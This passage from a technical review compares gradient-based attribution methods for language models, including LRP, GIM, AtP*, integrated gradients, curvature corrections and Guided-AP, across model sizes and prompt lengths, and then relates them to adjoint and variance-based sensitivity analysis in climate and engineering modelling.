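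Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also tested occlusion, which hides parts of the input and measures the change in the output. Occlusion doesn't use gradients, so it can serve as a control. In the Llama family, it improved on all three tasks from the smaller model to the larger one, from 0.54 to 0.78 on facts, 1.99 to 4.22 on word pairs and 2.00 to 3.39 on biographies. Gradient × input lost ground to occlusion on all three, and on facts it went from ahead to behind. We would expect this if gradient estimates got worse with model size. But in the Qwen family, gradient × input gained on occlusion in two of the three tasks.

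In the soft sufficiency test, a method with higher average scores also keeps more of the text, a flaw that *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects for. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and gradient × input kept 19. The random scores did better on soft sufficiency, at 0.132 compared with 0.086, although they contain no information about the model. If scores become more concentrated on a few tokens in larger models, the results could change even if the method ranks the tokens equally well. This weakens both groups' comparisons across model sizes.

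The same paper reports the result for the largest model in these studies, Llama-3.1-70B. Its two revised tests rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text, then combine the results for shares from 5% to 95%. A higher score is better on both tests.

| Model and method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.878 |
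| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.427 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Gradient × input beats random on sufficiency by about the same margin in both models, but its advantage on comprehensiveness disappears at 70 billion parameters. About two-thirds of that loss comes from BoolQ. On the two sentiment datasets, gradient × input is already slightly worse than random in the smaller model. The raw gradient stays just above random in the larger model, at 0.385.

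The larger model also ran with its weights rounded to 4 bits each so it would fit on one graphics processor, which means that precision changed along with size. And 70 billion parameters is not especially large, since GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

### Is the problem peculiar to gradients?

If explanations of every kind got worse in larger models, the gradient would not be the cause. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) tested LIME, a method that does not use gradients. They applied it to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a model that classifies text, from 22 to 304 million parameters. They used 100 examples from each of three datasets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and one of common-sense questions.

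Comprehensiveness was highest in the largest model on all three datasets. It rose from 0.785 to 0.823, from 0.726 to 0.778 and from 0.304 to 0.391 between the smallest and largest models. The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.03, so only the last increase is clearly larger than sampling noise.

Even that result may partly reflect the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness measures how far a probability falls, and a probability of 0.4 cannot fall by more than 0.4, so a model that gives its answers higher probabilities can score higher. The models' accuracy on the common-sense questions also rose, from 33% to 38%.

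Heyen and colleagues doubt the measure for a different reason. Deleting words from two unrelated sentences usually leaves them unrelated, so the prediction may not change even when LIME has found the right words.

They also compared LIME's top-scored words with words that people had highlighted. The overlap was about the same at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate. Heyen and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME does not match what the larger models are doing. That does not necessarily follow, because overlap with people's choices measures an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model. A model can become more accurate by using words that people would not highlight.

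LIME did not get worse over this range of sizes. But the largest DeBERTaV3 model is smaller than almost every model in the gradient studies, so we can learn little from this about whether a decline between 2 and 27 billion parameters would be specific to gradients. The occlusion results are more relevant because they come from the same models and tasks as the gradient results, but they are mixed.

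### Longer prompts

The evidence on prompt length is more limited and at first seems contradictory. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) (a different group from the one that studied attribution patching) tested seven popular methods for scoring input tokens. They used needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a relevant passage in a lot of irrelevant text, so they knew which tokens should be scored as important. The methods consistently gave irrelevant text a noticeable share of the importance, and the error grew as the prompt got longer.

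Ye and colleagues increased the number of worked examples from 10 to 50 and then 100. In Gemma-2-2B, gradient methods found the decisive example about as often as before, or more often, even though the chance of finding it at random fell from 20% to 2%. Asking the model to name the most helpful example worked steadily less well as the number of examples grew.

Both results could be right if the two groups measured different things. Suppose the relevant passage has 10 tokens that score 10 each, and every irrelevant token scores 0.05. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the irrelevant text gets 50 points to the passage's 100, or a third of the total. With 10,000, it gets 500 points, or 83%. The relevant tokens rank highest in both cases, so a researcher who looks at the ranking would see no problem, while one who adds up the scores would see the explanation getting much worse.

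Another difference is that the extra text in the needle-in-a-haystack tests is irrelevant, while the extra examples in the other experiment all illustrate the task. Those examples are also short, so even 100 of them do not make a long document.

The position of the important text also matters. In Gemma-2-2B, the summed gradient did better on one task when the decisive example came near the beginning, and integrated gradients did better on another when it came near the end. A test of prompt length therefore has to vary the position, or it may measure position bias instead of the effect of length.

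Explanations can also assign part of the score to text that the model writes itself. Ye and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 reason step by step before answering the adding-or-doubling questions. The summed gradient then ranked the decisive example in the top two only 38% of the time, and removing examples one at a time did so 17% of the time, slightly below chance. Removal assigned 82% of the total score to the model's own reasoning. That seems reasonable if the model had already worked out the rule there and was just copying the answer. To find out which example mattered, the researcher would have to explain the reasoning as well as the final answer.

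### What else differs between the models?

The task has the largest visible effect on the error. In Zhang and Wang's results, the error for Gemma-2-2B ranges from 7.4% to 51.7% depending on the task. The average error across tasks could therefore appear to rise with model size just because the larger models were tested on harder tasks.

Model family is nearly as troublesome, because families differ in training data, architecture and how they split text into tokens. Family labels can also mislead. The "GPT" models in Zhao and Shan's comparison are two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, plus GPT-J, which a different organisation built. Their largest OPT model is a version released by a third party.

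The choice of metric can also reverse a conclusion, as it does for Gemma in the results of Edin and colleagues. In attribution patching, estimates with large errors can still rank components fairly well. Zhang and Wang measured the agreement between the estimated and true rankings of attention heads with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The highest τ was 0.72, for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, where the error was 51.7%. Those estimates might be good enough for choosing a shortlist of components to patch, but not for measuring how large each effect is.

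The size of the perturbation matters because a straight-line estimate gets worse with distance. Suppose that moving an activation by δ changes the output by

gδ + ½hδ²

where g is the gradient and h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. The gradient estimate is gδ, so it misses ½hδ². Relative to the estimate, the error is hδ/2g, which doubles when δ doubles. With g = 1 and h = 0.2, a step of 1 gives an estimate of 1 and a true change of 1.1, an error of 10%. A step of 2 gives an estimate of 2 and a true change of 2.4, an error of 20%. The network is the same in both cases.

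Comparisons between models rarely hold this step constant. For factual recall and the greater-than task, Zhang and Wang replaced the token at position 3 with a random one. Because model families split text differently, the third token may be a different word in each, and replacing it may shift the activations by a different amount. On the indirect-object task, Pythia-410M has the largest error of the five models, and Zhang and Wang found that its shift was too large even for an estimate that includes the curvature. Its error may reflect that large shift more than its parameter count.

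Finally, researchers usually drop the prompts that a model gets wrong, so each model is tested on different prompts. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues did this for facts and word pairs. Zhao and Shan kept only the word pairs for which a model made the same prediction with and without the distracting sentence, which left between 37 and 149 prompts depending on the model. Filtering makes sense because it is hard to say what a correct explanation of a failed answer would highlight. But a larger model usually gets more prompts right, so its test probably includes some harder prompts that were dropped for the smaller model. Its explanations could then look worse only because its prompts are harder.

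### An experiment that would isolate size

A better experiment would compare models that differ only in size. The Pythia models are a reasonable choice because they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained them all on the same data in the same order. The researcher would give every model the same prompts, keep only the prompts that all of them answer correctly, and explain the gap between two logits so that differences in confidence don't distort the scores.

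For each model, the researcher would then measure the true effect of removing each token and patching each attention head, and compare these effects with the gradient estimates. Reporting both the size of the errors and the agreement between rankings would show whether a decline affects people who only need a list of the most important tokens or heads. The deletion tests should also include a random ordering and the best ordering that a search can find. The researcher could then scale each model's scores between the scores of these two orderings, so that a model that is merely less sensitive to missing words would not appear to have worse explanations.

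A researcher could separate the effect of perturbation size from that of curvature by moving each activation 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the way to its value on the reference prompt. The gradient should be accurate at 1% in any model. If the error grows faster with distance in larger models, those models have greater curvature. If it grows at the same rate but the activations have further to move, the extra distance explains the larger error.

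However, removing one component at a time would miss self-repair, because a near-zero gradient would match a near-zero effect and count as accurate. Zhang and Wang's error figures have this limitation because they compare the estimates with single patches. Also patching some pairs of components together could show whether self-repair becomes more common in larger models.

Researchers cannot use Pythia to separate the effects of depth and width, because its larger models generally have more of both. They would have to train new models, such as one with 12 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and another with 48 layers and 2,048 dimensions. Each has about 2.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, so parameter count could not explain worse gradient estimates in the 48-layer model. Repeating each prompt with different amounts of irrelevant text would test the effect of prompt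 length in the same models. Researchers would also need to train each design several times, because two models of the same size can differ by chance, and with only one model per size they could not distinguish that difference from an effect of scale.

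## How far can gradient methods be repaired?

On some tasks, repaired gradient methods can accurately estimate the effect of patching a single component. On factual recall, estimates based only on gradients still have large errors. The repairs are also designed to estimate different things, so a repair that better predicts the effect of changing several parts of a model together can be worse at predicting the effect of changing only one.

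### Changing the backward pass

The cheapest repairs keep the single backward pass and replace a few of the derivatives that backpropagation multiplies together with other numbers.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output logit and divides it among the neurons below, layer by layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the shares in each layer add up to the logit, and that an activation function passes its whole share down to its input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP as gradient × input with modified derivatives. For an activation function g with input z, the derivative is replaced with g(z)/z, the slope of the line from the origin to (z, g(z)).

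Replacing the derivative with a modified slope helps with saturation. For example, tanh levels off near 1, and at z = 5 its derivative is only 0.00018. Gradient × input therefore gives a score of 0.0009, although moving z to zero would lower the output by almost exactly 1. The modified slope is 0.2, which gives a score of 5 × 0.2 = 1 and matches that change.

Achtibat and colleagues extended LRP to attention in 2024 with a method called AttnLRP. When two numbers are multiplied, such as an attention weight and a value, AttnLRP gives each half the credit. In the earlier example of an output that needs both of two words, each word scores 0.5 instead of 1, so the scores add up to the actual drop. At the softmax, however, AttnLRP's rule is equivalent to gradient × input, so it does not correct attention self-repair.

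The halving rule's scores depend partly on the order in which a programmer happened to write the multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers score 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they score 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases.

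Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, combines the halving rule with two other changes. They justify halving with an example in which an input of 3 feeds both a query (4 × 3 = 12) and a key (5 × 3 = 15), whose product is 180. Gradient × input gives 360 because it counts the input's effect once through the query and again through the key, and halving restores 180. But if a component feeds only the query, the unmodified estimate of 180 is already right, and halving reduces it to 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for such components.

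GIM also holds the divisor in each normalisation step constant during the backward pass. In the earlier example, two components each added (1.5, 2) to the residual stream, and neither got any credit. With the divisor fixed at 5, each gets credit for (0.3, 0.4), half of the rescaled vector.

The remaining change targets attention self-repair. GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the softmax in the backward pass only, which spreads the weights more evenly. Suppose a head has scores of 5, 5 and 0 for three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. The table shows how much the output falls when one or both high scores drop to 0, and how much the gradient formula for attention scores predicts it will fall with the original and the flattened weights.

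| Scores lowered | Actual fall | Original weights | Flattened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.095 |
| Both | 0.330 | 0.017 | 0.189 |

Flattening the weights makes the estimate for both scores far better and the estimate for one score far worse.

Edin and colleagues compared GIM with other gradient methods on the removal tests. These are averages over their six datasets for Llama-3.1-8B:

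| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| AttnLRP | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| GIM | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Both modified backward passes perform much better than gradient × input, and about equally well. Of GIM's three changes, the temperature change seems to matter least. In Llama-3.2 1B, GIM's average comprehensiveness is 0.68. It falls to 0.46 without the fixed divisor and to 0.52 without halving, but only to 0.65 without the temperature change. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, leaving out the temperature change improved comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets.

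AtP*, by Kramár and colleagues, is a repair for attribution patching, and it aims at the effect of patching one component. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax exactly, as in the earlier Pythia-12B test, so the estimate is

(patched attention weights − original weights) × derivative of the output with respect to the weights

In the earlier example of a head whose weight on one position fell from 99% to below 0.5%, AtP* would use the actual fall instead of the 10-point fall the gradient predicts. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

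AtP* deals with cancellation by running the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. The component with a direct effect of +10 and an estimated indirect effect of −9.9 had a true total effect of +1. If its indirect effect runs through a single layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, while blocking most others still gives 0.1. In a 36-layer model the average is 0.38, which is still too low, but the component is less likely to be missing from a shortlist. The drawback is the extra computation, since a 36-layer model needs 36 backward passes.

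### Freezing attention

Another option is to explain a simplified version of the model. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025, replaces the MLP layers with a substitute built from more interpretable features. For a given prompt, it also freezes every attention pattern and normalisation divisor at its observed value. The path from one feature's output to the next feature's input then involves only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Its derivative is therefore constant, and gradient × input gives the exact contribution of one feature to the next.

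The contributions are exact only for the frozen model. If a prompt contains two dates and a head copies the right one, circuit tracing can show what the head copied and how later features used it, but not why the head attended to that date, because the method takes the attention pattern as given. In the real model, changing an early feature could also redirect the head to the other date.

Freezing attention can nonetheless improve the estimates. You et al. compared AttnLRP with an older version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants, using the language model BERT. On single sentences from film reviews, the frozen version's scores correlated at 0.52 with the measured effects of masking each token, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

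### Averaging many gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at perhaps 10 to 50 points and takes the mean. For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

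The scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This is because the rate of change of f along the path is the sum of the inputs' contributions, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Completeness means redundant inputs can get some credit. Suppose an answer needs only one of two sentences, so f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Each derivative is zero when both sentences are present, but averages ½ along the path from both absent to both present, so the sentences share the credit equally.

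Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but how that sum is divided among the words depends on the baseline. For the output x₁x₂, which needs both words, a baseline with neither word gives each a score of ½. A baseline with only the first word gives the first word 0 and the second word 1. Text has no obvious neutral baseline, so researchers use embeddings of spaces or padding tokens, or vectors of zeros. Most points between the baseline and the prompt are not embeddings of any token.

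The performance of integrated gradients varies a great deal between models. Edin and colleagues found that replacing gradient × input with integrated gradients raised average comprehensiveness from 0.14 to 0.55 in Gemma-2 2B but lowered it from 0.41 to 0.07 in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. In BERT, You and colleagues found almost no correlation between integrated gradients and the effects of masking single tokens (−0.05 on sentences and 0.00 on full reviews).

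SmoothGrad (Smilkov et al., 2017) averages gradients around the input instead of along a path. It adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient each time and takes the mean. This suits gradients that vary erratically from point to point, but it helps with saturation only if the noise is wide enough to reach the part of the curve that slopes. In the same saturating example, with x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves the input below 1, where the curve slopes, only 2.3% of the time. Multiplying the average gradient by the input then gives 0.05, when the right answer is 1. A standard deviation of 1 gives 0.32, but the score then reflects the model's behavior across a wide region around the prompt as much as at the prompt itself.

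### Adding the curvature

Attribution patching ignores curvature, so a natural next step is to estimate it. Let a be a component's activation, δ the change that patching makes to it, and M the output. Write φ(t) = M(a + tδ) for the output after a fraction t of the change. The true effect of patching is φ(1) − φ(0), and integrating by parts gives

true effect = φ′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) φ″(t) dt

Here φ′(0) is the gradient multiplied by δ, which is the attribution-patching estimate. The second derivative at the start, φ″(0), equals δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of M. If the curvature stayed constant, the integral would be half of this value, because 1 − t averages ½. So

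error = ½δᵀHδ + remainder

and the remainder comes entirely from changes in the curvature along the way. If those changes are at most L times the distance moved, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. It therefore shrinks quickly for small patches and grows quickly for large ones.

The Hessian of a large activation is too big to compute in full, but Zhang and Wang need only the product Hδ. A program can compute this by taking the gradient, multiplying it by δ to get a single number, and differentiating that number. Suppose M = a²b, and patching moves (a, b) from (1, 2) to (2, 3), so δ = (1, 1) and the true effect is 12 − 2 = 10. The gradient (2ab, a²) is (4, 1) at the start, so the usual estimate is 4 + 1 = 5. Multiplying the gradient by δ gives 2ab + a², whose derivatives are 2b + 2a = 6 and 2a = 2. So Hδ = (6, 2), the correction is ½ × (6 + 2) = 4, and the new estimate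 is 9.

The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each. Using two steps instead of one raises the estimate in the example to 9.75 and cuts the error from 1 to 0.25. In general, the bound on the error is proportional to 1/K².

Zhang and Wang report these errors for the five attention heads with the largest true effects:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
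|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Llama, the correction removes most of the error on the indirect-object task but less than a tenth of the error on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error.

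A better estimate can also change which heads a researcher studies. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest effect on the indirect-object task. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The one-step correction moves it up to 12th.

Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients separately for each head, moving only that head's activation. With enough steps, this should reproduce the true patching effect exactly. But on the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The lack of improvement suggests a mismatch between the path and the patch being measured, or a numerical problem. Either could also be inflating the errors on factual recall.

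A better argument for the correction is that it takes less compute. Integrated gradients for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt at 10 steps, or about 25 GPU-days per task. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours for the larger models. Part of the saving comes from computing Hδ for all components at once, which can mix their effects. If a and b in the example were separate components, patching a alone would change the output by 6. The gradient predicts 4, and a's own curvature adds the missing 2. But a's share of the joint product also includes its interaction with b, which raises the correction to 3 and the estimate to 7.

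Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

|δᵀHδ| / (2 × |gradient estimate|)

In the example, the score is 4/5 = 0.8, which means curvature could change the answer substantially. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the components it flagged were false alarms. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the flagged components to save compute. However, computing the score exactly already involves computing the one-step correction, so applying it takes no extra compute. The score seems more useful for deciding which components should get extra steps or an actual patch.

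### Measuring a few components exactly

Researchers already check the components with the highest attribution-patching estimates by actually patching them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use some of these measurements to correct the estimates for components that nobody patches. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the fact that many components' errors have the same sign on a given prompt.

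Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements for each MLP layer. It sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and patches a small random sample from each. It then adds the median error in the sample to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron. It uses the remaining measurements to patch the neurons with the largest estimates, and replaces those estimates with the measured effects.

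The sample of neurons has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error on Gemma-2-9B's indirect-object task was nearly twice as large as with no shift. Neurons with large estimates have unusual errors, so their median is a poor correction for the others.

The fairest baseline for Guided-AP is patching more of the top-ranked neurons for the same computing time. Compared with this baseline, Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 17.5% lower in Qwen3-32B, depending on the task. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model, Guided-AP patched only about 1% of the neurons in each layer, and patching top-ranked neurons alone took 6 to 15 times as long to reach the same accuracy. These results cover three MLP layers per model, and for Qwen3-32B only 10 to 40 prompts per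 task.

The correction helps little if a researcher only wants a list of the most important neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, both approaches found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The correction mainly improves the estimates for the thousands of neurons with small effects, which matters if the researcher wants to add up their contributions.

Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the error in estimated average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, without patching on the new prompts. But on the indirect-object task, it raised the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large. They project that, where the method works, it needs 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation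 as the initial measurements used.

### Why do two papers disagree about GIM?

GIM beats plain gradients in the tests by Edin and colleagues, but Zhang and Wang found it significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In Llama-3.1-8B, GIM had an error of 30.6% on the indirect-object task, compared with 19.8% for attribution patching, and 71.4% on factual recall, compared with 53.2%. GIM also ranked heads less accurately. On factual recall, it found 24% of the five most important heads, while attribution patching found 46%.

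Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each group measured. Zhang and Wang patched one head at a time and treated the result as the true effect. Edin and colleagues removed many tokens together, or kept only the highest-scored connections and replaced all the others. The example with two equal attention scores shows how a method can do well on joint changes and badly on single ones. Flattening the weights raised the estimate for changing both scores together from 5% to 57% of the true effect, but made the estimate for changing one score alone 29 times too large.

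Results from BERT support this explanation. You et al. measured the exact effect of masking each token, then used those effects as scores in a test that removes tokens cumulatively. The exact effects scored slightly worse than AttnLRP on sentences (0.78 compared with 0.83) and much worse on full reviews (3.14 compared with 6.36). Ranking tokens by their exact individual effects therefore did not give the best order for removing many of them.

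The two groups also used the same circuit benchmark, which keeps only the highest-scored connections and measures how much of the model's performance remains, over a range of circuit sizes. Higher benchmark scores are better, and they can exceed 1 because removing harmful connections can improve on the full model. The groups' scores for plain attribution patching differ by no more than about 0.02 in the five settings below, so it is reasonable to compare their other results.

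| Model and task | Plain attribution patching | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.19 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.97 | 2.52 |

More accurate estimates of single effects lead to better circuits, but GIM equals or beats the five-step correction in every row, despite its larger errors on single heads. Its advantage may come partly from distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the sign of the scores, GIM does only about as well as integrated gradients.

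Some of the conflict remains unexplained. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, while AtP* reduced it to 2.9% and the curvature correction to 1.0%. That comparison included heads beyond the five most important, so GIM may help with typical heads and hurt with the most important ones. Zhang and Wang also mention only GIM's softmax change when they describe their implementation, so they may not have tested the full method.

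Edin and colleagues agree that the right estimate depends on the question. The joint effect is relevant if a change would alter several interacting attention scores, and the individual effect is relevant otherwise. GIM assumes that every change alters all the interacting scores. This is hard to check for a change early in the model, because it could reach later attention scores by many routes.

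## Why did climate and engineering modellers move beyond local derivatives?

Modellers in climate science and engineering kept using derivatives, but added other methods because they began to study the effects of large uncertainties in many inputs at once, and averages over long periods. Even a correctly calculated derivative may help little with either.

### Adjoint models

A weather model starts from estimates of temperature, wind and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional grid. It computes what these values will be a short time later, then repeats this step until it reaches the forecast time. Suppose a forecaster wants to know which starting values most affect tomorrow's pressure over London. A coarse global grid of 128 by 64 points with 31 levels has about 254,000 temperatures alone, so changing them one at a time would take about 254,000 forecasts.

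An adjoint model computes all of these sensitivities in one backward run. After an ordinary forecast, it takes the derivative of the chosen output with respect to the final state and works back through the time steps:

gradient at step t = (derivatives of step t)ᵀ × gradient at step t + 1

Backpropagation is the adjoint calculation with layers in place of time steps. Higgs (2026), writing from a weather-modelling perspective, describes a neural network's saliency map as an adjoint-style sensitivity calculation.

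Forecasters still use adjoints to combine a model with new observations, a process called data assimilation. They express the mismatch between the two as a single number, compute its gradient with respect to every starting value, and adjust the starting values to reduce it. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, names sensitivity analysis as the main application of adjoints. He adds that the results hold over longer forecasts than many people expect from a linear approximation, although chaos eventually limits how long those forecasts can be.

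### The ball in the cube

Derivatives suit small corrections to a state that forecasters already know fairly well, but many inputs to climate and engineering models are much less certain. A modeller may know the rate of some process only to within a factor of 100. A derivative at the best guess then describes the model's behaviour in only a tiny part of the plausible range.

A common response is to move each input to the ends of its range while holding the others at their best guesses. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how little of the input space this covers. If each input's range is rescaled to length 1, the possible combinations of three inputs fill a cube with the best guess at its centre. Moving one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of a face but never a corner, and every point reached lies within the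 ball that just touches the faces.

With n inputs, the ball fills this fraction of the cube:

π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ × Γ(n/2 + 1))

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The result is 79% for two inputs, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. Even this is generous, because the points lie only on the lines through the centre, not throughout the ball.

Saltelli (2016) goes too far in comparing leaving the other 99.75% unexplored to "total blindness" about what the model does. If the effects of the inputs add up, a modeller can learn everything about the model by trying several values of each input in turn, whatever the volume of the ball. A thousand random points would also leave most of a ten-dimensional cube far from any sample.

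The unexplored volume matters when inputs interact. Take

f = x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₂

with both inputs between −½ and ½. The last term is zero whenever either input is at its central value of 0, so no one-at-a-time run can reveal it. Raising either input to ½ adds ½ to the output, which suggests that raising both would add 1. It actually adds 3.5. If the inputs vary independently and evenly over their ranges, the interaction accounts for 81% of the output's variance. A modeller who had changed only one input at a time would have no sign that anything was missing.

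### Varying everything together

Statisticians had faced this problem much earlier, in laboratory and field experiments. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces the solution to Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1920s and 1930s, and to the factorial designs that became widespread in the 1950s. A factorial experiment tests combinations of inputs, so it can separate each input's own effect from the effects of interactions. But testing every combination of ten inputs at five values each would take about 9.8 million runs.

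Modellers therefore turned to sampling. In the early 1970s, Robert Cukier and co-workers developed the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test, or FAST, which found its main use in chemistry. It varies every input at once, each at its own frequency, and measures those frequencies in the output. An input with a strong effect produces a strong signal at its frequency.

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed the variance-based indices that later became standard, publishing them in Russian in 1990 and in English in 1993. He spent much of his career on Monte Carlo methods, which estimate quantities by random sampling. The question behind the indices, as Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026) describe it in *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)*, is how much of the uncertainty in an output each uncertain input causes. Sobol' also helped develop measures that average derivatives over the whole range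 of the inputs.

Engineers had a practical reason to care about this question because they had to judge whether underground nuclear waste repositories would stay safe over very long periods, using models with many uncertain parameters. From the late 1980s, an international group compared such models and included a benchmark for sensitivity analysis. US laboratories and the European Commission's research centre in Italy developed the methods further, and a regular conference series began in 1995. By 2009, European Commission guidance on assessing policies mentioned interactions between key parameters. In a seminar, Tarantola (2010) quotes another text that recommends evaluating each input while all the others also vary.

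### Useless gradients in chaotic systems

Climate modellers had a separate problem with derivatives. In 1986, M. C. G. Hall used an adjoint to estimate how doubling carbon dioxide would affect near-surface air temperature in a simplified model of the atmosphere. From ten simulated days, he calculated a warming of 0.12 K, whereas models that included an ocean gave 1.5 to 4.5 K. Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, explain that Hall's derivative was consistent with direct calculations for his set-up, which held sea temperatures fixed. Most of the warming occurs only if the sea warms too, which takes far longer than ten days.

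Hall had raised the possibility of using much longer simulations. Lea and colleagues showed why this would not work, using equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified description of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here r is proportional to the temperature difference across the fluid, and z is related to the flow of heat. The average of z over a long run represents the climate. Lea and colleagues ran the system at closely spaced values of r, each time for 131 time units, or about 100 circuits of its orbit. The average rose almost linearly, by about 0.96 per unit increase in r.

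They then computed the derivative of the same average with an adjoint. In runs of 2.26 time units, the derivatives peaked near 10,000 in both directions. In the runs of 131 units, they reached about 10¹⁰⁰. These were accurate derivatives of the simulated averages.

The cause is chaos, in which the effect of a tiny change grows exponentially. For r between 35 and 40, the size of the derivative grew roughly as e^(1.12t), doubling every 0.6 time units. The distance between two real simulations is limited because both stay within the same bounded region. But the derivative tracks an infinitesimal difference, which has no such limit, so it keeps growing for as long as the simulation runs.

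A graph of the average against r is therefore nearly straight but covered in tiny, very steep ripples. Longer runs make the ripples smaller and also steeper. The function

f(r) = 0.96r + 0.01 sin(1,000,000r)

behaves in a similar way. It never strays more than 0.01 from a straight line, yet its derivative swings between about −10,000 and 10,000. Anyone who changed r by 1 and compared the two outputs would get a slope within 0.02 of the right answer.

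Lea and colleagues made the adjoint partly usable by cutting the long run into 299 segments of 0.44 time units and averaging their derivatives. Over much of the range of r, the average was within about 10% of the true slope, and it took the same amount of computation as the single useless derivative over the whole run. But its accuracy depended heavily on the length of the segments. Segments of 0.1 units were too short for the system to respond, so the estimates were too low everywhere. Segments of 0.66 units reduced the bias that remained at low r, but the estimates scattered more widely. Lea and colleagues doubted that the method would be reliable in a full climate model, which has several chaotic processes with different timescales. They suggested using it to pick out important parameters, then changing those parameters by a finite amount and rerunning the model.

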